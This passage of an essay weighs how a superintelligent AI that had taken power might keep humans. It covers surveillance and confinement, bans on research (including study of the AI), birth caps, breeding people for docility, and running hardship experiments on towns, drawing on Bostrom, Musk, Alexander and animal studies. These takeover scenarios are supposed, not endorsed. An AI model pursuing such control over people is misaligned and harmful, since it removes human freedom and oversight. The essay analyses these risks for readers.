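Building a rival takes many people, so a keeper would worry more about organisations than about friendships. It might separate people if it couldn't listen to them, but if everyone had a guard, friendships would add no work. In a town of 10,000 people, 10,000 guards would hear every conversation between friends, even though there are about 50 million possible pairs.

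Travel is a security risk mainly because it brings people near things they could steal or break. A keeper could fence off its chip factories and launch sites instead of confining people, and would have less to fence off once most of its industry was in space. Children would take many years to become capable of building a superintelligence, so a keeper worried about security would probably care more about what they learned than about how many there were.

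That leaves privacy, which is the good a keeper would most want to take in exchange for allowing the others.

### Confinement or surveillance

An AI that spares humans can make them harmless by limiting what they can reach or by watching what they do. As a made-up example, suppose it keeps 10,000 people, ten of whom try to do it serious harm each year, and it will tolerate one success every 100,000 years.

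| Where people can go | Attempts that would succeed if nobody watched | Share the keeper must catch |
|---|---|---|
| A cell | 1 in a million | None |
| A walled town | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| A whole continent | 1 in 100 | 99.99% |

A keeper could safely give people complete privacy if it held them in cells, but if it let them roam a continent, they could have almost none. As monitoring takes fewer resources, a keeper can let people go further by watching them more closely. In the town with a camera in every room, people had neither privacy nor freedom of movement. A keeper that placed no value on either might well use both walls and cameras, since each makes it slightly safer.

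The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) examined a human version of this trade-off in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asked how states could survive if a new technology let almost anyone destroy a city. One answer is a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

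Bostrom's figure of $140 per person per year illustrates what a low enough price would make possible, and is not a costed plan. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total is about $1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1% of world GDP after adjusting for local prices and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. That is 38 cents a day for each person, less than it costs to feed someone almost anywhere. This agrees with Shulman's comparison, even though Bostrom's system depends on human officers and needs no superintelligence.

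If states couldn't monitor everyone, Bostrom suggests they might preemptively lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack. They could end up imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With better information, they could let most of those people go.

Bostrom also warns that a system like this would take many years to build. A new custodian could start with the phones and cameras people already have, but it might rely on confinement until it had better surveillance. People could therefore have the least freedom of movement in the early years and gain more as they lost their privacy.

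The surviving humans might keep some privacy from each other. The surveillance tag Bostrom imagines blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names unless they are needed for an investigation. An AI custodian that never told anyone what it saw would spare people much of what they fear from surveillance, such as gossip or an angry employer. But Bostrom thinks people who believe everything is on the record may become guarded and bland, and that could happen even if only a machine were listening.

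### Cattle with GPS collars

Farmers have begun to make the same trade with cattle. A virtual fence is a line on a map, enforced by a GPS collar that plays a warning sound when the animal reaches the line and shocks it if it keeps going. *Behavior Classification of Cattle in a Virtual Fencing System* describes this as a flexible alternative to physical fences, which break up landscapes and get in the way of wildlife. The collar gives no signals while the animals stay inside the boundary, but it lets the farmer monitor them far more closely than a wire fence would. The collars in *Training Rarámuri Criollo Cattle to Virtual Fencing in a Chaparral Rangeland* can send position and movement data every 15 minutes, and another brand does so every minute.

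Most cattle quickly learn to avoid a shock when warned. Pinto, Bodt and colleagues (2026), in *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy*, trained 171 cattle over 12 days. On the first day, the cattle avoided a shock after about 50% of warnings, and by the last day after 83%. Eighteen animals crossed the line on the second day, 18 on the third, one on the fourth, and none after that. Differences between individual animals accounted for 39% of the variation in how well they did.

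The evidence on welfare is mixed. *Welfare indicators for young dairy heifers managed with virtual fencing* (Liffen, Vaccargiu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 heifers behind virtual fences with 15 behind electric ones for 110 days. Both groups spent similar amounts of time grazing and lying down. But the heifers with virtual fences had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their hair (18.6 picograms per milligram against 11.6) and gained less weight (85 kilograms against 111). The weight difference is hard to interpret because the electric fence lost power for a while and the heifers behind it got into fresh grass. Cortisol can also rise with exercise, and the researchers didn't account for hair colour, which affects the reading.

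The burden fell unevenly. Two heifers kept testing the boundary and received 511 and 619 warnings on their worst days. The researchers had to remove both from the trial because they got more shocks than the ethical permit allowed. In another trial, *Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle*, one breed received more shocks per warning than the other throughout. If an AI kept humans within a boundary, it could likewise make life miserable for the few who kept testing it, even if most people seldom thought about it.

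Liffen and colleagues compared one kind of fence with another, so their results can't show how either group would have fared without a fence. Cattle also presumably don't mind being tracked, whereas people would know what the collar was for. The trials do show that cheap tracking can replace walls, but this might not give anyone more room, because a keeper that can move a fence in seconds can also move it inwards. Partway through the trials, the researchers used the virtual boundary to halve the heifers' paddock because this suited their grazing plan.

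### Living with closed fields of inquiry

Even a generous AI custodian might ban some areas of research. Bostrom argues that limited bans can make sense for human societies too, and gives the example of research into laser enrichment of uranium, which could make nuclear weapons easier to build. Few people would find life less meaningful because they couldn't enrich uranium. The same is probably true of training large AIs, so a narrow ban would leave nearly all work, art, sport and scholarship untouched.

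The ban might spread to other fields. Research on algorithms overlaps with mathematics, and research on brains could reveal how to build a mind that runs on 20 watts. Cryptography could help people hide their plans. If the custodian closed these fields, many people would lose the work they cared about most. Others would probably avoid neighbouring subjects to be safe, especially if the ban's limits were unclear. A clear rule about equipment would do less damage than a vague rule about dangerous ideas.

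These losses would matter even if the AI had already made the discoveries. People enjoy working out things that others already know, as they do with crosswords, and a ban would take that away. The worst ban would be on studying the AI itself. People could live busy and satisfying lives without studying it, but they could never find out how the most powerful thing in their world worked, or whether it meant to keep treating them well.

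### What would loosen the limits

Bostrom distinguishes between harms that states must prevent and harms they can deal with afterwards. If one person could destroy a city, the police would have to stop every attempt. Pollution builds up slowly, so governments can punish polluters later, even if a few escape. A new custodian might see human AI research as a threat it must prevent. Once no single project could seriously hurt it, it could treat that research more like pollution. It could watch for large power use, shut down any project that grew too big, and leave people's homes alone.

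Expansion into space would also help. A rival that launched its spacecraft ten years after the custodian's would be about ten light years behind if both travelled at close to the speed of light. People on Earth could then threaten only a small part of what the custodian had, unless their AI found a way to subvert the rest by radio. Lasting peace among the AIs would remove the danger of a rival recruiting people.

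Soares thinks it unlikely that people would be confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". He mostly expects them to die instead. Shulman replied that if people survived with a small share of resources, the AI could avoid imposing either restriction while giving up little.

An AI custodian might continue the surveillance even if it would lose little by stopping. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who warns that compulsory cameras in homes would be hard to dismantle once established, even if governments had used them scrupulously for years. Human governments change and sometimes run short of money. But a custodian could stay in power indefinitely and run its cameras on a negligible amount of energy, so even if the danger disappeared, it would have no reason to switch them off unless it cared, at least slightly, that people wanted to be alone.

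## Whether humans would be free to have children

Babies pose little threat to a custodian, so it would have hardly any security reason to limit births. Population growth is a better reason, because reproduction is the only one of the five goods whose resource needs compound. A person who wants friends or privacy wants about the same amount every year, but a child may grow up and have children, who may have more.

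### How quickly people could fill their share

A population that grows by 1% a year is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 years (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). Starting from today's 8.3 billion, it would reach 174 trillion people. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need ten times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Just under 3,000 years from now, the population would need the Sun's entire output.

More room would only postpone crowding. Suppose a custodian let people settle everything they could reach, and they spread out in all directions at a steady speed. The volume they occupy would grow with the cube of the time, so after *t* years it would be growing by a fraction 3/*t* a year, which falls below 1% after 300 years. From then on, a population growing 1% a year would get more crowded every year, even if it spread at the speed of light. A perfectly kind AI would face this limit too, so a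 cap on births is not in itself a sign that a custodian doesn't care.

A cap need not forbid children, though, even if medicine ends death. Suppose nobody dies and every couple has exactly one child. Each generation is half the size of the one before, so a population that starts with *N* people grows to *N* + *N*/2 + *N*/4 + ..., which never exceeds 2*N*. If every couple has two children, each generation is as large as the first, so the population grows by *N* per generation rather than exponentially. The table assumes that a generation lasts 30 years and that every child grows up and finds a partner.

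| Children per couple | Population after 1,000 years if nobody dies | Population after 1,000 years if people die as they do now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just under 2 times the start | About one person |
| 2 | 34 times | No change |
| 3 | About 1.9 million times | About 650,000 times |

A custodian that set aside room for twice the initial number of people could therefore let every couple have one child, forever. If it let sunlight keep reaching Earth and each person used 10 kilowatts, immortal couples with two children each would take about 60,000 years to need all of that light. By then, each person would have less than nine square metres of land. If the population instead grew by 1% a year, it would need all the light in under 800 years.

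A population cap would do the most harm if it left no room for growth. In a town that must stay at 10,000 people, the number of births each year is 10,000 divided by the average lifespan. If people live to 80, that allows 125 births a year. If they live to 1,000, it allows ten. If they never die, it allows none, so a custodian that cured ageing but refused to enlarge the town would keep its residents healthy but prevent them from having children.

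### When a cap would first bind

On present trends, a fairly loose cap on population would never take effect. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the latest edition, projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts fertility at 2.3 births per woman, close to the 2.1 that keeps a population steady in the long run. A cap of 11 billion would therefore make no difference this century, while a cap at today's 8.3 billion would limit the population immediately and still be limiting it in 2100.

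Even that may overstate future growth. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projected that fertility would fall below 2.1 around 2050. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the two economists expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. They fitted a model to 236 countries and found country-specific downward fertility trends in 219, none of which is levelling off.

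The size of the human population in the very long run depends on whether fertility recovers. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, calculate that without a recovery, the period with more than two billion people alive would last only 400 years, and four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. In that case, an AI custodian would not need to cap the population.

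These projections are about people who grow old and bear most of the burden of raising their children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. A custodian could change that by providing free houses and tireless childcare, though it might not. Prosperity alone doesn't change it, since fertility in Singapore, one of the richest countries in Asia, fell to 0.87 children per woman in 2025. Nobody knows how many children people would want if they stayed young for centuries, but a couple who had one every fifty years for a thousand years would have twenty.

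A minority can also grow fast even if the average birth rate is low. If one person in a thousand belonged to a community that grew by 1% a year, and its children kept its customs, the community would be as large as today's whole population in about 700 years. So a cap that didn't affect most people could still severely restrict those who care most about large families. It would restrict them less if the custodian capped the total rather than the number of children per couple, because people who wanted no children would leave room for people who wanted four.

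### How many people each motive calls for

An AI with some kindness towards people would presumably let them have as many children as they wanted, up to what their share of resources could support. An AI that valued the species but not the individuals in it would need far fewer people than are alive now, and the minimum would depend mostly on genetics.

Conservation biologists often start from the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. Both numbers refer to *effective population size*, which is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one does. A population with effective size *N*ₑ loses about 1/(2*N*ₑ) of its variety each generation. At 50 the loss is 1%, which *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, describes as slow enough to prevent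 rapid inbreeding in the short term. For the long term, Franklin wanted new mutations to replace variety as fast as chance removed it, as *Neutral Genetic Diversity in Mixed Mating Systems* explains. If mutation adds back about a thousandth each generation, the gain and loss balance at an *N*ₑ of 500.

A real population has to be larger than its effective size because many members are too old or young to breed and some leave far more offspring than others. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a recommendation of five to ten times the effective size. Under the 50/500 rule, that means 250 to 500 people in the short term and 2,500 to 5,000 in the long term. Some biologists want to double the rule's effective sizes to 100 and 1,000, while others think 50 and 500 are sufficient, according to the discussion of British otters in *Spatio‐Temporal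 Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*.

The estimates specific to humans come from people planning voyages to other stars, where nobody can join or leave. The anthropologist John Moore estimated that a 200-year trip would need 150 to 180 people, according to Frédéric Marin's *HERITAGE* (2017). In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) found a lower number for a 6,300-year trip. Their program simulates a ship with room for 500. Each year, it determines who dies, pairs men and women of permitted age at random, and checks whether they can have a child. About half the simulated voyages succeeded when they started with 25 men and 25 women, and all of them succeeded with 98 people.

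Cameron Smith's *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) estimates that a voyage of only 150 years would need 14,000 to 44,000 people, and recommends 40,000, of whom 23,400 would be of breeding age. Smith used formulas and models from population genetics and allowed for at least one severe catastrophe. Marin and Beluffi object that his figure doesn't rest on repeated simulations. But they left out mutation, selection and the random loss of genes, which Smith included, and they call their own figure of 98 a lower limit.

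Keeping only 98 people also requires strict control over reproduction. On Marin and Beluffi's ship, people may have children only between the ages of 32 and 40 and never with a relative, and conceptions stop whenever the ship is 90% full. A custodian that kept 98 people would have to impose similar rules, whereas 40,000 people could mostly make these choices for themselves.

Even a kinder custodian could cause extinction by restricting births too tightly. When Marin and Beluffi's simulations applied a fixed rule of about two children per woman, with births allowed only between the ages of 35 and 40, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 after about 1,300 years. Because some people are infertile and some die young, a population in which nobody may have more than two children gradually dies out. Their later runs avoided this by allowing an average of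 three children per woman whenever there was room, provided that the range of permitted ages was wide enough.

A patient AI could reduce humanity to 40,000 people without killing anyone. If each couple had one child, this would take about 18 generations, or 530 years. Once the population was that small, or if fertility stayed low on its own, the AI might press people to have children they didn't want. These estimates all assume ordinary reproduction. An AI that could restart humanity from genetic data, as Nesov suggests, might decide that the species was safe even with no living humans.

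### An AI curious only about people who already exist

An AI might have a motive to keep existing humans but prevent new ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander criticises Elon Musk's idea that an AI made as curious as possible would be safe because it would find humans interesting. Alexander points out that training rewards curious-looking behaviour, which many different goals can produce. One of them is curiosity only about things that exist. An AI with this goal would explore jungles and icy moons just as its trainers hoped. Once in charge, it might ban people from having children, because it has no interest in what a nonexistent child would do and a real one would only complicate matters.

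Alexander offers this as an illustration of how training can go wrong and doesn't claim it is likely. The same problem can arise with motives that sound much kinder, such as that of the made-up AI described earlier, which loses a point for every human death. If people are mortal, every birth leads to another death, so this AI does best by preventing births and looking after the living extremely well. Nesov's rule of respecting beings who already exist is safer here, provided that it includes respecting people's wish to have children. If the rule covers only their bodies and property, it doesn't protect their freedom to start a family.

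### How human keepers limit breeding

Many zoos limit breeding because they lack space. *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos* (Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2026) covers 774 mammal populations in North American and European zoos from 1970 to 2023. Better care now lets most zoo animals outlive their wild relatives, and the old animals take up space that young ones would need. Many zoos respond with hormonal contraception, castration, or keeping males and females apart. The share of mature females that reproduce was falling in 49% of the North American populations and 68% of the European ones. In another 15% of the North American populations and 7% of the European ones, it had reached zero at some point before 2023.

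These keepers also accept small populations. In 2023, 79% of the North American populations and 63% of the European ones had fewer than 150 animals, well below what the 50/500 rule requires even in the short term. Zoos can sometimes compensate by exchanging animals, but a custodian that held all the surviving humans could not.

The other method is to let animals breed and kill the surplus. Nuremberg Zoo's *Baboon Population Management* states that the zoo had 43 Guinea baboons in an enclosure meant for 25 and killed twelve of them on 29 July 2025. According to the Associated Press' *German zoo faces protests after killing 12 healthy baboons*, the zoo had sent 16 baboons to Paris and China since 2011, until those zoos filled up too. It had also tried contraception and given up. Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW that the zoo refused to stop breeding altogether because its conservation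 work needs a population that reproduces. *Individuals Matter*, a review of welfare in zoos, quotes a 2020 *Le Monde* estimate that European zoos kill 3,000 to 5,000 animals a year to manage their populations.

The veterinary researcher Marcus Clauss and his colleagues think zoos should let animals breed and cull more of the surplus. In the University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos*, Clauss argues that contraception deprives adult animals of one of their most basic drives and leaves the population too old to sustain itself. This position follows from putting the population first. An AI that took the same view of humans might let everyone have children and then kill some people, which would make the freedom to reproduce worth little.

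Even an AI that was fond of humans might stop them from having children. Most American cat and dog owners have their pets sterilised to avoid unwanted litters, not because they dislike the animals. An AI that cared about people in the same way could feed them well, keep them company and sterilise them all without believing it had harmed them.

Unlike baboons, humans can understand a space limit, so a custodian could tell a town how many people it had room for and let the residents decide how to stay within that number. They might divide the permitted births equally, trade them or take turns. They would probably disagree about the method, but they would still have far more say over their families than any zoo animal has, and the custodian would need no extra resources.

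### Choosing who has children

Whether or not a keeper capped how many children people have, it could use selective breeding to control who has them. Zoos already use software that takes account of relatedness when they plan which animals to breed. They do this to preserve genetic variety, but a keeper that wanted humans for a particular feature would select for that feature, like the AI Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, which clones or engineers ever more symmetrical people.

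Livestock breeders let only the best animals reproduce, so each generation has few parents. A herd of 1,000 cows and ten bulls has an effective size of only about 40, because half of every calf's genes come from one of the ten bulls. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* reports that hardly any livestock breed reaches an effective size of 1,000, the proposed long-term threshold. The Swedish Mountain cattle in that study have an effective size of around 130. Farmers still get what they want from such animals, and an AI with a narrow motive for keeping humans might be just as satisfied with inbred ones.

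Breeding could also change what people are like. Suppose that 40% of the variation in how docile people are is heritable, and the keeper lets only the more docile half of each generation have children. Those parents would average 0.8 standard deviations above their generation in docility, and their children would average 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8) above it. If the gain held steady for ten generations, or 300 years, the average person would be more docile than 99.9% of the people alive at the start. An AI able to edit genes could presumably make the same change in one generation.

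A breeding programme would be much harder to undo than a cap on births. People who wanted children could have them once the custodian lifted a cap, but if it ended a breeding programme after 300 years, everyone alive would still be the kind of person it had selected for, and they might see no reason to reverse the changes.

An AI custodian that gave extra birth permits to cooperative couples would be selectively breeding humans for obedience, to the extent that obedience is heritable, even if everyone chose their own partner and nobody knew this was happening. Allocating the extra permits by lottery would avoid such selection.

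## Whether an AI that wants data would let humans live naturally

An AI that wanted to know what people are like would have a reason not to breed them for obedience, because it would then be studying traits it had produced itself. Elon Musk goes further and argues that curiosity would make an AI keep humanity safe. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. "To a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity," he said (Shin, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, 2023). He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

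Musk was still making this argument in 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". He argued that by wiping people out, the AI would gain only a few more robots much like the ones it already had, and would lose "the information associated with humanity". He added that these were probabilities, not certainties. That July he told *The Economist* that a curious, truth-seeking AI "will foster humanity", according to a transcript by Cockatoo.

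The point about identical robots is the strongest part of the argument. If each further copy of a robot teaches the AI less than the one before, it might well give up a few copies to keep something different. But Patel objected that people may be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots, and repeated that extra copies of the same robot add little. That doesn't answer the objection, because the AI could turn people into something new instead of another copy. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that an AI might build other minds to study, and that the most fascinating ones it could build would almost certainly not be human.

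Musk doesn't expect people to stay in charge. In an October 2026 interview, which the Chinese business site Huxiu published in translation as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he compared future humans to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people watch from a distance without trying to rule them. A reserve would be better than most outcomes under an AI with narrow motives, since people there would have company, room to roam and children. But people have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories to study them.

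### What else a curious AI might do

In his reply to Musk on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers what an AI that found humans interesting might do with them. It might find their suffering more interesting than their flourishing. If it found both interesting, it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened.

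The share of people subjected to hardship would depend on how many experiments the AI ran at once. The world's 8.3 billion people would fill roughly 830,000 towns of 10,000. Suppose the AI wants to know whether a hardship changes a town's average behaviour by a tenth of the standard deviation between towns. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold, it needs about 1,570 towns with the hardship and as many without. One such experiment would leave 99.8% of towns without the hardship. About 260 at once, each using different towns, would take up every town and put half of humanity under some hardship. Testing several hardships in the same towns would require fewer towns but would be worse for the people in them.

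An AI might also lose interest in human flourishing. Alexander mentions scientists who made colonies of extremely happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to questions such as how long a rat struggles before it drowns. Similarly, after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might prefer to study intelligent lizards.

The AI also might not find the same things interesting about humans that people do. Alexander suggests that if the most complex thing about humans turned out to be how their fingerprints form, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats. By some mathematical definitions of complexity, random noise is more complex than a person.

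Alexander doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. The AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles and simulate the rest, perhaps as crudely as *SimCity* simulates its residents. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy their bodies, run simulations until it had learned enough, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

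Several of these possibilities depend on the AI learning as much from people in tanks as from people living ordinary lives. Research on laboratory animals gives a reason to doubt that it would.

### How cages change results

Scientists use at least 120 million mice and rats a year and keep most of them in cages the size of a shoebox. *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (Cait et al., 2022) combined 214 studies of 6,495 animals to measure how these cages affect health. Each study compared conventional cages with "enriched" ones, which had extras such as running wheels, nesting material, or things to climb and gnaw. The animals in both kinds of cage had similar company, so isolation couldn't explain any difference in their health.

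In most of the studies, researchers induced a disease, such as a tumour or a stroke, and measured its severity. The table gives the housing effect in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individuals differ. The last column converts this figure, assuming that each group's results follow a bell curve.

| | Studies | Effect of conventional cages | Better-housed animals that did better than the average animal in a conventional cage |
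|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 72 | 0.71 | 76% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 10 | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stroke | 56 | 0.87 | 81% |
| Signs of anxiety | 28 | 0.91 | 82% |
| Signs of depression | 26 | 1.24 | 89% |

Animals in conventional cages were also 48% more likely to die at any given time, and their median survival was about 9% shorter. Only about a third of the studies reported that the people scoring the animals didn't know how each one had been housed. But Cait and colleagues calculate that bias from such knowledge is too small to explain the results, which also persisted when they corrected for unpublished negative findings. They couldn't tell which improvements to the cages mattered most.

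These findings show that the cages make animals sicker, but sicker animals don't necessarily give researchers wrong answers. If a cage made every mouse equally ill, a drug that worked would still appear to work. The problem is more serious when an experiment's result depends on the cage. Cait and colleagues say their analysis can't show how often that happens, but they cite several cases. In one, a growth factor helped rats recover from strokes only if they had better housing. In another, certain mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease impaired mice's thinking in conventional cages but not in better ones.

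Bare cages don't seem to make results more consistent. Cait and colleagues found no more variation among animals in enriched housing than in bare cages. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories*, a review of reviews, describes how Crabbe and colleagues tested several strains of mice in three laboratories, using the same procedures in each. The laboratory still affected six of the eight things they measured, and for five of them it changed how the strains compared.

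### Mice let out of the laboratory

Other researchers have moved laboratory mice outdoors. A standard test of anxiety in mice uses a raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones. Caged mice explore the open arms once and then avoid them, and common anti-anxiety drugs don't remove this fear, according to ScienceAlert. *Transfer to a naturalistic setting restructures fear responses in laboratory mice* (Zipple, Loflin and Kuo, 2025) reports that moving adult mice to a large field enclosure prevented or reversed the fear.

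The experiment released 44 mice. Live Science's *Lab mice that 'touch grass' are less anxious* reports that after a week outdoors, mice that had already learned to fear the open arms spent twice as long in them as mice that had stayed in cages. The fear that had seemed natural to mice was partly an effect of living in cages. Zipple compared ordinary laboratory research to studying only prisoners in solitary confinement.

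An animal's resistance to disease can depend on where it lives. *Trichuris muris as a tool for holistic discovery research* describes an experiment by Leung and colleagues in which mice from a strain known to resist large doses of a parasitic worm lost that resistance outdoors. Live Science recounts the case of TGN1412, an antibody drug that looked promising in laboratory mice but nearly killed the first six healthy volunteers to take it in 2006. In later research, the drug activated cells that calm the immune system when given to laboratory mice, but cells that drive an immune attack when given to mice living in wilder conditions.

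Some natural behaviour survives laboratory breeding. Ramanujan (2024) describes an earlier Cornell experiment in which laboratory males released outdoors behaved essentially like genetically wild males, but the females did not behave like wild females. Generations of laboratory breeding may have changed the females in ways that living outdoors can't undo. If so, an AI that kept people in cells for generations might not be able to restore their natural behaviour by releasing them.

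The best reason to expect a data-seeking AI to let people live naturally is that it would otherwise get wrong answers. Human scientists have often accepted that risk, though. Of the 71 studies in the Cait analysis that described their conventional cages, 57 used cages with neither nesting material nor shelter, and the share was no lower among studies published since 2010. Zipple acknowledges that outdoor enclosures take money and effort to set up and give researchers less control. An AI with the resources of a star could build the enclosures, but it would still have to want accurate answers to questions that require them.

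### How natural a life each question requires

Even the mice outdoors were confined and monitored. *Assessing immune phenotypes using simple proxy measures* covers 193 mice that researchers released over three summers into enclosures of about 180 square metres. The walls were 1.5 metres high and extended 80 centimetres underground. An electric fence kept out ground predators, and fishing line hung with pieces of pie plate kept out birds. Cameras and electronic tags recorded what the mice did.

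In *Genetic and environmental interactions contribute to immune variation in rewilded mice*, researchers released only females, to prevent breeding. *Rewilding catalyzes maturation of the humoral immune system* used cells from the spleen and bone marrow, which meant killing the mice. In both studies, researchers supplied the parts of nature relevant to their questions, such as soil, microbes and other mice, and left out the rest.

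An AI could study blood clotting or the knee-jerk reflex almost anywhere, using a few people for a few minutes each. To study immunity or fear, it would have to give people realistic surroundings and varied experiences, but it wouldn't have to let them leave.

To learn how languages change, why religions spread or what makes governments fall, the AI would have to let people make their own decisions and live with the results for generations. It would learn little about how people govern themselves from a constitution it could overrule at any time.

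An AI that took power openly would have difficulty collecting data on how humans naturally live, because people who know they have been conquered no longer live as they did before. It could instead hide, as the AI does in Tegmark's "protector god" scenario, or raise new communities that had never heard of it. Otherwise, the only record of undisturbed human society would date from before the takeover, and much of that record is already in archives, which the AI could study without keeping humans alive.

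Natural living also means living without help. If the AI cured a plague or stopped a war, it would no longer be observing what people do by themselves. It would therefore have a reason not to interfere, like a film crew watching a drought kill a herd of elephants. For most of history, about half of all children died before growing up, and an AI that wanted to see humanity in its natural state might restore those conditions.

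### How long people would stay useful

Musk's argument requires the AI's interest to last. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another page of their supplement, that an AI needn't enjoy learning to be good at it. It could estimate how useful a piece of information would be and collect it only when that was worth the effort. They think a superintelligence would most likely work this way, and that one that started out curious might replace its curiosity with this calculation.

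In one thought experiment, an AI wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once further trials stopped improving the cheesecake, the AI would settle on the best recipe and never experiment again. People kept for data would be part of the experimental phase, which could last a very long time and still end.

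Scientists are already trying to replace some of the animals they use in research. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to replace some animal tests with computer models and lab-grown human tissue, starting with antibody drugs. That December it proposed letting developers of some antibodies shorten or skip six-month toxicity tests on monkeys.

The comparison with humans under an AI is imperfect. Drug companies use mice and monkeys as stand-ins for people, but the animals aren't very good ones. Cait and colleagues cite estimates that 86% to 91% of drugs that seem to work in animals fail in human trials, so human tissue can be a better substitute than a live mouse. An AI curious about humans themselves could study them directly, and a model would have to be extremely good to replace them.

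A superintelligence might not take long to model human physiology. A society would be harder to model because small events can have large effects, but the AI may not need to predict which society comes next. If it only wants to know what societies tend to do, it can run a simulation thousands of times, whereas real people provide only one history, at the speed of human lives. It might keep a few thousand people as test subjects to check the model against.

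If a simulation is detailed enough to replace real people, the simulated people might be able to suffer. Alexander doesn't know whether they would be conscious and thinks the AI wouldn't care. If they were conscious, the AI could make the people of one simulated town suffer through the same plague a thousand times.

### Humans as evidence about aliens

Human data might stay useful for much longer to an AI that spreads through space, because it could eventually meet other civilisations. Some participants in online debates argue that it would keep studying humans to work out what those civilisations might be like, since humans are the only species it knows of that developed science and built an AI.

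Information of this kind is worth something only if it could change what the AI does. Suppose the AI must choose between trading openly with aliens and guarding against them. Trading is worth 100 if they are peaceful and nothing if they are hostile, while guarding is worth 60 either way. If it thinks there is a 50% chance they are peaceful, trading is worth 50 on average, so it guards. Research on humans that moved its estimate to 45% or 55% would be worth nothing, because the AI would still guard. Research equally likely to move the estimate to 20% or 80% would be worth 10, because half the time the AI would switch to trading and expect 80 instead of 60.

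With billions of galaxies at stake, even a tiny improvement in the outcome could justify keeping humans. If preserving the Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources, the research only has to improve the outcome by slightly more than a billionth. So this version of the data motive can hold even if people take up resources the AI wants for something else.

But the AI would have other ways to learn about aliens. It could study its own history, since the civilisations it meets may be run by AIs too. It could examine other animals for clues about how intelligence evolves, or design new intelligent species and see what they do. A single human history is only one example, however long the AI watches it. To learn how much civilisations vary, it would want many human societies that began under different conditions and had no contact with each other.

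In this research, humans would again be stand-ins for something else, like laboratory mice. The AI would have reason to make their circumstances as unlike ordinary human life as it expected alien life to be. It might be especially interested in how societies respond to invasion, since that could help it predict how aliens would respond to the AI.

### Which of the five goods would help the research

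The efficiency principle implies that an AI that kept people for data would let them live well only where doing so gave it better data. It would often let them live in communities, because it couldn't learn much about friendship, families or politics from isolated people. People would probably be free to move within the study area, which might be as large as a continent. But an AI comparing separate societies would stop people from travelling between them, since travellers would spread ideas and habits and spoil the comparison.

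An AI studying culture would want people to have meaningful things to do, and it would have good reason not to share its own discoveries with them. Whether they could have children would depend on how long the research lasted. The AI would need families to study how institutions develop over centuries, but it might forbid births during a study of a few months, for the same reason that the researchers released only female mice.

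An AI that wants data about people would have a reason to deny them privacy. Books and interviews leave out what people say and do when they believe they are alone, so the AI would learn more from a camera in a bedroom than from one in a town square. People behave differently when they know someone is watching, so the AI would also have a reason to hide the cameras, and people might at least feel that they had privacy.

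An AI's desire for data would not in itself protect people from suffering. An AI that wanted to see how a town copes with famine would have no reason to send food, and if the harvests stayed good, it might have a reason to ruin one.

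## Whether contentment would be manufactured instead

An AI that wanted people to be happy might have no reason to leave their minds alone. Friends, children, interesting work, room to travel and privacy all tend to make people happier, but only indirectly and not every time. Acting directly on the brain could be quicker and more reliable. An AI that wanted accurate data about people would have a reason not to do this, since people it had made content would tell it little about anyone else.

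### Bostrom's electrodes

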